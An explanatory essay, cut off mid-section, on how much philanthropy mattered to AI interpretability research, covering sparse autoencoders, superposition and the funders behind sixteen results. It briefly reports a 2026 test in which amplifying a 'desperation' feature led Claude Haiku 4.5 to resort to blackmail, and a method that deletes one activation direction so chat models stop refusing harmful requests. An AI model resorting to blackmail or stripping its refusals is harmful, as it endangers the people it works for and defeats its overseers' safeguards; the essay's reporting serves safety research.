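# Whether philanthropy mattered to AI interpretability once companies and investors funded it

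## What interpretability is and who has paid for it

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so even the people who train one usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Money for interpretability research has come from AI companies, venture investors, universities, governments, and philanthropists who worry that advanced AI could escape human control.

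Companies and investors now put a good deal of money into interpretability, which raises the question of how much philanthropists' grants mattered. Without those grants, some advances might have come years later or never, while companies would have made others anyway. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what interpretability researchers do and who employs them.

### What researchers look for inside a network

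A neural network performs a long series of calculations. Text goes in as numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The weights are learned in training and stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is one number, usually near zero when the input is unrelated to what the neuron detects.

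Anyone can examine the internals of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. Only the developer and the people it gives access to can examine the internals of Claude or OpenAI's most capable models.

The numbers inside a model explain little on their own, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that match something a person can name, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Most researchers assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, and that the further the activations reach along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, calls this the linear representation hypothesis and reports good evidence that it holds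 for some concepts, along with counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all.

The simplest tool for finding a feature is a probe. A researcher collects a few thousand sentences, labels each one (true or false, say), records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the information is present inside the model. Probes take little compute, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A probe also detects only a correlation, so the model may not use the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the best-known case. Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one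 of their models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. In an early image network, Amodei explains, a neuron that detects cars takes input from neurons that detect wheels and checks that the wheels are at the bottom. Language models have circuits too. When a user asks one of Anthropic's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

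Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation into parts and steps. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. In older branches of interpretability, some researchers build models simple enough to understand from the start, such as decision trees, and others ask which parts of an input influenced a particular decision.

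### Why one neuron seems to stand for several things

The obvious way to study a network is neuron by neuron, and this worked for a while with image networks. Then researchers kept finding "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous, in Google's early image network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority were what Amodei calls "an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts.

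The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and letting the concepts overlap. The overlap causes little confusion when each concept is rare. For example, few pages of text discuss both Byzantine coins and dishwasher repair, so those two concepts can share neurons.

In autumn 2026 researchers at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, challenged this account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1 and attributed its muddled neurons to flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according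 to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. The digest also cites two sceptics: Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Among the activations that mattered, most neurons had one role, or one role that far outweighed the rest, though some were polysemantic. This is a single model, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in networks being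 readable. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that neurons are hopeless mixtures, which led the field to spend years on a tool for unmixing them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Its first half, the encoder, takes a list of activations x and turns it into a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … fₘ, none of them below zero. Its second half, the decoder, stores one direction d for each feature and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ. (Most versions also add a constant, which changes nothing important.) In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many recorded activations:

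loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activations and the reconstructed ones. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each active feature. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

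Suppose a model has only two neurons and its autoencoder has three features: French text, with direction (1, 0); legal text, with direction (0, 1); and cooking, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The researcher sets λ to 0.1, and an input produces the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder could describe these activations in several ways.

| Feature strengths | Rebuilt activations | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
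|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| French 3, legal 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cooking 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooking 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Two of the descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, and the penalty favours the one that uses a single feature. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to both French and cooking and would call it polysemantic, but the autoencoder separates the two. The loss is lowest when the feature's strength is slightly understated, at 4.95 instead of 5, and real autoencoders trained this way do understate feature strengths. A French legal document could produce exactly the same activations, (3, 4), and the autoencoder would attribute them to cooking, so the method depends on such coincidences being rare.

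Full-scale models have many more features. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Autoencoders also copy a model's activations far from perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text tend to have no good feature for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat transcripts have one. Researchers want features that people can understand, and sparsity is only a stand-in for that. Even so, in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse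 autoencoders as a valuable tool.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the most important philanthropic funder here. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became interested in AI because it thought advanced systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them. Its *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for AI safety research, listed 21 areas. Seven were under model transparency, including probes for monitoring, new ways of finding features, and benchmarks for comparing methods. Open Philanthropy offered to fund anything from computing credits to a new professor's laboratory or a new organisation. It also acknowledged that there were still few practical uses in which interpretability beat methods that look only at a model's outputs.

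Other philanthropies fund this field on a smaller scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes many small grants, often to individuals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, which commissioned the review by Sharkey and colleagues.

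Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, pay salaries and supply computing power and access to their own models. Anthropic made interpretability a central part of its work from the start, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have teams. Their reasons are partly commercial. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage in industries that especially value explanations, and notes that mortgage lenders must by law explain their decisions. Safety has become a more pressing reason. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so Anthropic increasingly needs to inspect activations to catch misbehaviour. The company has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

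Venture-backed firms rely on investors' money until customers pay enough. Goodfire, the largest such firm in interpretability, sells a platform for understanding and altering models. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among the company's partners. Goodfire's investors overlap with the field's other funders. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among them, and Eric Schmidt, already a philanthropic funder of the field, joined the next round. OpenAI considered buying the firm outright, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

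Universities pay professors and some students, and often let them choose their own subjects. Governments fund part of their research through bodies such as the US National Science Foundation. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017, and Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers.

One project can draw on nearly all of these. Of the 29 people who signed the review for Schmidt Sciences, nine gave a university as their affiliation and five gave Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of the rest worked at small research organisations. A philanthropy commissioned the review, but the signatories had developed much of their expertise while other organisations paid their salaries.

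### A short chronology

- 2017: Chris Olah and colleagues at Google publish a method of generating the image to which a given neuron responds most strongly.
- March 2020 to April 2021: Olah, now at OpenAI, and colleagues publish the original Circuits articles in the online journal Distill.
- December 2021: Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded that year, publishes a mathematical framework for circuits in language models. It is the earliest paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's running list of its interpretability work.
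- September 2022: Anthropic reproduces superposition in toy models small enough to understand completely.
- October 2023: Anthropic uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer language model. Other researchers arrive at the method in parallel.
- May 2024: Anthropic does the same with Claude 3 Sonnet.
- March 2025: Anthropic traces the steps by which another commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, responds to single prompts.
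- April 2025: Open Philanthropy closes applications to its call for AI safety research.
- December 2025: Google DeepMind's team announces, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.
- February 2026: Goodfire raises money at a valuation of more than a billion dollars.
- November 2026: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Goodfire and three other organisations will work inside the company, with access to unreleased models and records. Goodfire will analyse model internals, an arrangement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares to contract work.

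Nearly all the research on this list came out of companies. Neither that fact nor a list of grants is enough to show how much philanthropy mattered.

### What it means for money to have mattered

The counterfactual impact of a sum of money is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, so every estimate of its impact rests on indirect evidence.

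Suppose a foundation gives a university researcher $300,000, and she uses it to find the feature that becomes active when a model is undergoing a safety test. Her paper thanks the foundation, but the acknowledgement doesn't show what difference the grant made. If a team at a frontier lab would have published the same discovery eight months later, the grant brought it forward by eight months. Or suppose her university had set aside money for the project and spent it on a colleague's work once the grant arrived. The discovery would have come on the same day without the foundation, and the real effect of the grant was the colleague's work. Grantmakers call this funging. The discovery depended on the foundation for its existence only if no lab was near the result and nobody else would have paid for the work.

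A foundation can also get too little credit. Suppose the grant also pays for a student who learns to do the research, then joins a lab and makes a larger discovery there on a company salary. The foundation appears in no record of that discovery, but without the grant the student might have gone into another field.

Four grades cover the range of what philanthropy can have done for an advance.

| Grade | Without philanthropic money | Evidence that points to it |
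|---|---|---|
| Enabled | The advance would probably still not exist | Grants paid for the decisive work, no other payer was in sight, and no other group was close |
| Sped up | The advance would have come, but later | Grants paid for people, tools or early results, while others were working towards the same thing |
| Followed | The advance would have come at about the same time | Others made the advance first, and grants then paid for copying, testing or extending it |
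| No visible part | The advance would have come as it did, as far as anyone can tell | Neither the papers nor the grant records nor the authors' careers show philanthropic money |

The word "visible" is needed because some donors give privately and few researchers publish a full account of who paid for their training. A grade also measures only whether and when an advance arrived, not what it was worth. If Cammarata is right about neurons, some of the money that went into sparse autoencoders, whoever gave it, sped up a detour. Even then, later work that follows from a grant should count. A philanthropist who paid for a test that exposed the faults of sparse autoencoders may have done more for the field than one who paid for a bigger autoencoder.

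## Who paid for the best-known results: papers and grant records

The table below traces sixteen results to the organisations that paid for them. To reduce the risk of favouring one payer, it includes results that Sharkey and colleagues use in their 2025 review to tell the history of mechanistic interpretability or explain one of its main methods, and those that have been among the main results since. Where many papers share a method, the table includes only the best known. The results on latent knowledge and refusal stretch these criteria a little. They are included as examples of probing and of steering a model through its activations, which the review treats as methods.

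The rule has its own biases. A philanthropy commissioned the review, and the review's signatories wrote many of the papers on the list. The list also leaves out grants and company projects that produced no results.

Information on who paid for each result comes from acknowledgements, authors' affiliations and grant pages. The grades are the four already described, plus "at most sped up" for cases where philanthropic funding was peripheral, such as an earlier grant to one of many authors, and may have made no difference. Philanthropic support for an author's career counts only where an acknowledgement or a grant page records it.

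Some of the teams are small organisations. Conjecture is a London start-up with private investors. Redwood Research and Apollo Research relied mainly on grants when they did the work listed here. EleutherAI is a research collective that publishes open-weight models, and MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors.

| Date | Result | Team | Who paid | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
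| November 2017 | Feature visualisation: a generated image shows what a neuron responds to | Google | Google | No visible part |
| March 2020 to April 2021 | Vision circuits: simple detectors combine into detectors for curves, wheels and cars | OpenAI | OpenAI | At most sped up |
| December 2021 and March 2022 | Transformer circuits and induction heads: some components look for an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever followed it | Anthropic | Anthropic | No visible part |
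| February 2022 | ROME: a small change to one layer's weights rewrites a single fact | MIT, the Technion and others | American and Israeli public money, academic fellowships; Open Philanthropy afterwards | Followed |
| November 2022 | A circuit in GPT-2: 26 components work out who receives an object in a sentence about two people | Redwood Research | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Sped up, perhaps enabled |
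| December 2022 | Latent knowledge: one direction separates true statements from false ones, without labelled examples | Mainly Berkeley | An Open Philanthropy fellowship, some help from an Anthropic co-founder | Sped up |
| December 2022 | Sparse autoencoders on artificial data: they recover features that the researchers planted | Conjecture | Investors | No visible part |
| January 2023 | Grokking: a network learns addition by trigonometry long before its test scores improve | Neel Nanda and others | No funder named; mentoring from Anthropic | At most sped up |
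| September 2023 | Sparse autoencoders on language models: the features are easier to interpret than neurons | EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and others | Grants and donated computing | Sped up |
| October 2023 | Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model, in much greater detail | Anthropic | Anthropic | At most sped up |
| March 2024 | Sparse feature circuits: circuits built from autoencoder features instead of neurons | Northeastern University and others | Open Philanthropy, other donors and public money | Sped up |
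| April to August 2024 | Sparse autoencoders on large models: millions of features | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The three companies | At most sped up |
| June 2024 | Refusal: deleting one direction stops chat models from refusing harmful requests | MATS participants and mentors | Philanthropists, through MATS | Sped up |
| January 2025 | Parameter decomposition: a way to split a model's weights, instead of its activations, into parts | Apollo Research | Mainly grants | Perhaps enabled |
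| March 2025 | Attribution graphs: the steps by which a model answers a single prompt | Anthropic | Anthropic | At most sped up |
| Autumn 2026 | Neurons as units: most of the neurons that matter in a language model have one main role | Goodfire | Investors | No visible part |

Companies or their investors paid for eight of the sixteen results, including the earliest and the latest. Grants paid for much of the work behind six others. ROME was mostly publicly funded when it first appeared, and Nanda names no funder for the grokking result.

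OpenAI's work on vision circuits would be graded "no visible part" if not for a large general grant to OpenAI. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years. Nothing connects that money specifically to the circuits work, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so the grant probably had little effect on the work.

The case that philanthropy was needed is strongest for Redwood's circuit and Apollo's parameter decomposition. The month Apollo published its method, Sharkey and colleagues observed in a review that researchers mostly study activations and pay little attention to how the weights compute them. That suggests few others were close to the same result, although Sharkey also worked on the method and so had some reason to see a gap there. Goodfire later continued work on parameter decomposition with investors' money.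 The case is weaker for the refusal direction, because other groups were already steering models along directions in their activations and one of them would probably have found it soon, though several of those groups also depended on grants.

### Open Philanthropy's grants and the papers near them

When a grant and a paper involve the same person, it matters which came first, as with David Bau, now a professor at Northeastern University. He co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. The researchers scrambled a model's activations for a phrase such as "the Eiffel Tower", then restored them one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The activations that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last word of the phrase. By slightly changing the weights of one such layer,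 ROME could make the model place the tower in Rome.

They tested the method on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model. After an edit, the model gave the false fact a higher probability than the true one 99.9 per cent of the time, and 88.6 per cent of the time with a reworded prompt. An edit should not change related facts, such as the Louvre being in Paris. For these, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 74.1 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit.

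DARPA paid for part of this work. The Israel Science Foundation, the Azrieli Foundation and a Viterbi fellowship supported one author. The Azrieli money is philanthropic, but it was a general fellowship for young academics, unrelated to AI safety. The original version of the paper, from February 2022, does not mention Open Philanthropy.

Two months later, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) announced $14,459,002 for a group of projects and named 24 recipients, including Bau. The ROME discovery was already public before the grant, but the final version of the paper credits Open Philanthropy. Someone who read only that version would wrongly conclude that philanthropy had helped pay for the discovery.

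Philanthropy may still have mattered for later work. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. In March 2024 Bau and others published sparse feature circuits, which trace a model's behaviour to autoencoder features. They used the method to find and switch off features that a classifier should have ignored, such as a person's gender when it was guessing their profession. Open Philanthropy supported several of the authors, alongside American and Israeli public funders. Anthropic published its attribution graphs, which have a similar aim, a year later, so something like sparse feature circuits would probably have arrived anyway, but people outside the company would have waited longer for it.

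The result on latent knowledge has a closer tie to a grant. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a statement is true, without telling the search which statements were true. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. The search then looked for a direction that assigns the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ and makes this quantity small:

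(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The right-hand term penalises the uninformative solution of giving both statements a probability of one half. On average over five models, the method identified the right answer using the direction 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the model directly. A direction found with one kind of question often worked on others. The researchers did not test the method on models that were actively lying, the case that worries people most.

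Burns had an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship for doctoral students. The team also thanks Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and for "resources early on in the project". Dan Klein, a co-author, was on Open Philanthropy's April 2022 list of grants for research on truthful and honest AI, but the acknowledgements do not mention that grant. "Sped up" seems the fairest grade, because a doctoral student at Berkeley would probably have found another stipend, though perhaps one that left less freedom to choose an unusual topic.

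Later work on the same problem had a still more mixed set of funders. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) thanks Open Philanthropy, the image-generator company Stability AI, the cloud company CoreWeave and the New Science Foundation. The acknowledgement gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it alone how much credit each funder deserves.

Open Philanthropy also gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research on interpretability. His best-known early result concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly does well. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. (The total wraps round to zero at 113, as hours do at twelve on a clock.) The network had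 learned to treat numbers as angles. For a few frequencies w it computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them with a familiar identity:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. As a check, the researchers kept only the terms the theory predicts in the neurons' activations, and the network's error fell by 77 per cent.

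Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could watch it form. It grew between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training data, while scores on new examples stayed poor. Those scores improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of measuring progress inside a network.

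Nanda and his co-authors name no funder. Nanda thanks Anthropic's interpretability team, especially Chris Olah, for mentoring him while he was there, "without which this investigation would never have happened". People write generous acknowledgements, so "never" may be too strong. Someone counting grants would have linked this result to Open Philanthropy, if to anyone, but the help that Nanda considered decisive came from a company.

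Another grant went to a project that produced no landmark result. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to FAR AI, a non-profit research group, for work led by Alex Tamkin on a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Tamkin and others later published a method that forces a network's activations into a discrete code. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as one route to models that are readable by design, but add that many such attempts have reduced performance without preventing superposition from returning.

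### Three teams and one method

Sparse autoencoders offer the best test of whether any one funder was essential, because three teams with different funders worked on them within a year. If the teams worked independently, losing any one funder would still have left two teams to make the same advance. The more the teams shared ideas and people, the weaker this inference is.

Anthropic published its toy models of superposition in September 2022 and suggested undoing superposition with dictionary learning, a family of older techniques. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* followed up on the suggestion in December. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made artificial activations by mixing known features, with twice as many features as dimensions and only a few active at once. They then trained a simple sparse autoencoder on the mixtures and compared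 the directions it learned with those of the known features. To their surprise, it recovered nearly all of them, even when it had several times more features than it needed.

On a small real language model, the results looked so different that Conjecture's researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had found anything genuine. They also warned that applying the method to a large model might cost more than training the model had. Conjecture published early so that others could build on the idea, but it did not release its code. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, posted in April 2023, the team admitted it had had little time for the project since.

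Newcomers funded by grants continued this work. In June 2023 *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, published with working code online, confirmed the result on artificial data. By September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had applied the method to two open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. Autoencoder features scored far better than neurons or directions from older statistical methods, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer. The autoencoders also reproduced the models' activations only roughly. Replacing one layer's activations in the smaller model with the autoencoder's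 copy raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

Less than a month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported Anthropic's version in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a tiny model, with one layer and 512 neurons, much more thoroughly. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, while the autoencoder produced separate features for patterns such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. They also found that more training data made the features sharper.

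| | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2022 | September 2023 | October 2023 |
| Material | Artificial data and a six-layer language model | Two open-weight models, with 6 and 24 layers | A one-layer model trained for research |
| Autoencoder training data | Mostly artificial | About 10 million tokens | About 8 billion tokens |
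| Authors | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| Payer | Investors | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, MATS, donated computing | Anthropic |

One of the Cunningham paper's authors wrote *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* days after Anthropic's release. He believed each team had been "pleasantly surprised" to find the other doing similar work, and he saw the agreement between them as a form of replication. Bricken and colleagues also describe the outside work as an independent response to Anthropic's toy models. By these accounts, two funders paid for work that led to the same discovery within weeks of each other.

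The acknowledgements show much more contact than that. Conjecture's researchers thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on their December 2022 report. By June 2023 Bricken was at Anthropic and had replicated their result, as the grant-funded replicators noted at the time. Bricken also made Anthropic's initial sparse autoencoder and argued for the approach, according to the company's contribution statement. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, gave feedback on an earlier version of the Cunningham paper, and four of that paper's five authors commented on Anthropic's. So the surprise must have come early or been about the details.

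The teams still ran separate experiments, using different models, studying different parts of them and writing their own code. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the method works, though not that two groups with no contact would both have thought of it. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team for concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several approaches.

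Anthropic had spent a lot of time on one of the others, building models without superposition from the start, much like Tamkin's project. It stopped after finding that neurons can have more than one meaning even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues explain why with the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one input, the average prediction error is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

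Sharkey, who had the most reason to claim a large effect, later estimated that Conjecture's report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. Conjecture's money came from investors, so that gain can't be credited to philanthropy. Judging by the date of Anthropic's paper, the grants behind the Cunningham paper brought a published demonstration on language models forward by a few weeks at most. They also paid for public code and for evidence from models with more than one layer, which Bricken and colleagues cite as a sign that the method could work on larger models. Anthropic may have published sooner because others were close behind, but nothing in the record shows this.

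So philanthropy was not essential to this advance. That doesn't show Anthropic was dispensable, because the Conjecture report and the Cunningham paper both trace back to its toy models. The best evidence that the field could have managed without Anthropic is earlier work from outside this circle. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a language model, building on methods that Olshausen helped develop in the 1990s to explain the brain's visual system. Few people in AI safety followed up on this work at the time, and Anthropic later gave researchers a reason to use the methods.

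### Scaling up, on company money

After October 2023, the main question was whether autoencoders would work on models that people use. As an example of the computing demands, Bricken and colleagues noted that for a layer 10,000 neurons wide, an autoencoder with a hundred times as many features would itself need about 20 billion weights. They expected much of the remaining work to be engineering and scaling, which frontier labs are good at.

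In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token (a word or part of one), and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. Others had to do with deception, flattery or security flaws in code. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million that did.

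No outside funder could have paid for this result at the time, because Claude's weights are private. The only visible link to philanthropy is through some of the paper's 26 authors. Hoagy Cunningham, who had worked on the earlier paper with help from MATS, was by then at Anthropic, as were Tamkin and Monte MacDiarmid, who was also on Open Philanthropy's list of April 2022. Like Cunningham's team, Templeton and colleagues studied the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, whereas Anthropic's previous paper had studied neurons. The company gives technical reasons for the change, chiefly that it takes less computation, so it is unclear whether the grant-funded work influenced it.

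OpenAI published its 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 in June 2024. Three of its authors, Leo Gao, Jeff Wu and Henk Tillman, appear in the Cunningham paper's acknowledgements for feedback or discussions. Google DeepMind's team developed its own variants and released autoencoders for the company's open-weight Gemma models that summer. The team's April 2024 update links to Conjecture's report. By June, Anthropic was trying out both OpenAI's and DeepMind's designs. Three companies were then paying for the same line of research and learning from one another within weeks, and a philanthropist's withdrawal would hardly have slowed the work.

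Companies have continued to fund this line of research. In May 2026 Anthropic described two features in one of its models that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to red. Suppressing the other did not, because that feature mostly fed into web designers' numerical colour codes. The researchers applied the same analysis to features for desperation. Strengthening one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test where it normally refuses, but other features that looked much the same did not have this effect.

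### What acknowledgements leave out

Papers usually acknowledge grants in a sentence but show salaries only as affiliations, which makes grants look larger than they are. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team, which had hired ten people in 2023. Anthropic's papers don't list this spending as funding, and their acknowledgements thank colleagues and outside readers.

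CoreWeave supplied the computers for the Cunningham paper, and OpenAI gave credits for the models that described and scored the features. The paper mentions these donations, but that doesn't show how important they were. A typical training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, and the OpenAI models were on public sale, so the team could probably have paid for both out of a modest grant. The scarce resource was several people's time over some months, and philanthropists paid for much of it.

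Mentoring is even harder to trace. Sharkey supervised the Cunningham project and worked at Apollo Research when the paper appeared, so whoever paid Sharkey's salary also contributed to the paper. Anthropic's staff helped train Nanda, who later, as an outside researcher, replicated the company's autoencoder result, released two trained autoencoders and wrote a tutorial for beginners. Anthropic published a summary of the replication alongside its own paper.

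Acknowledgements can also omit philanthropic money. The latent-knowledge paper does not mention Klein's grant, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* does not mention MacDiarmid's or Tamkin's earlier funding. Authors have little reason to list a grant that paid for a previous project.

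## Redwood Research: a case study of a philanthropic programme

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the largest early interpretability programme that philanthropists funded. It opened in 2021, took up interpretability at the end of that year, and had largely given it up by mid-2023. A company helped it get started, but almost all its money came from grants, so its record is a fairly direct test of what philanthropy could buy.

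### Money and staff

By early 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million. Open Philanthropy gave $9.42 million through four grants in 2021 and another $10.7 million in August 2022, meant to last 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.27 million. Roughly a third of the total, $7 million, went to Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran for several AI safety organisations, which left about $14 million for Redwood's own work. The FTX Future Fund had promised a further $6.6 million, but the money never arrived because the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy later gave another $5.3 million.

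Open Philanthropy gave all of this as general support, so the grant records don't show how much paid for interpretability. The $14 million is best read as an upper limit on the interpretability funding, because it also covered Redwood's first project, an attempt to stop a language model from ever continuing a story with an injury, and a general machine-learning bootcamp that ran twice.

Redwood had between 6 and 15 research staff over its first two years, and about 10 in early 2023. It paid junior and mid-level engineers $150,000 to $250,000, several times what an academic researcher in the area earned but often less than a company would have paid.

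Redwood's move into interpretability began when Anthropic shared its work on transformer circuits with Redwood before publication, according to Shlegeris and Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, thought the subject suited his talent for inventing mathematical concepts, which he now considers a poor reason for choosing it.

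### The circuit that picks the right name

Redwood's best-known result is about how GPT-2 small, an open-weight model from 2019, continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A reader would expect "Mary", the indirect object, and the model usually prefers it to "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to find everything in the model that produces this preference. Shlegeris, one of the five authors, recalls telling the team to look for the biggest circuit ever.

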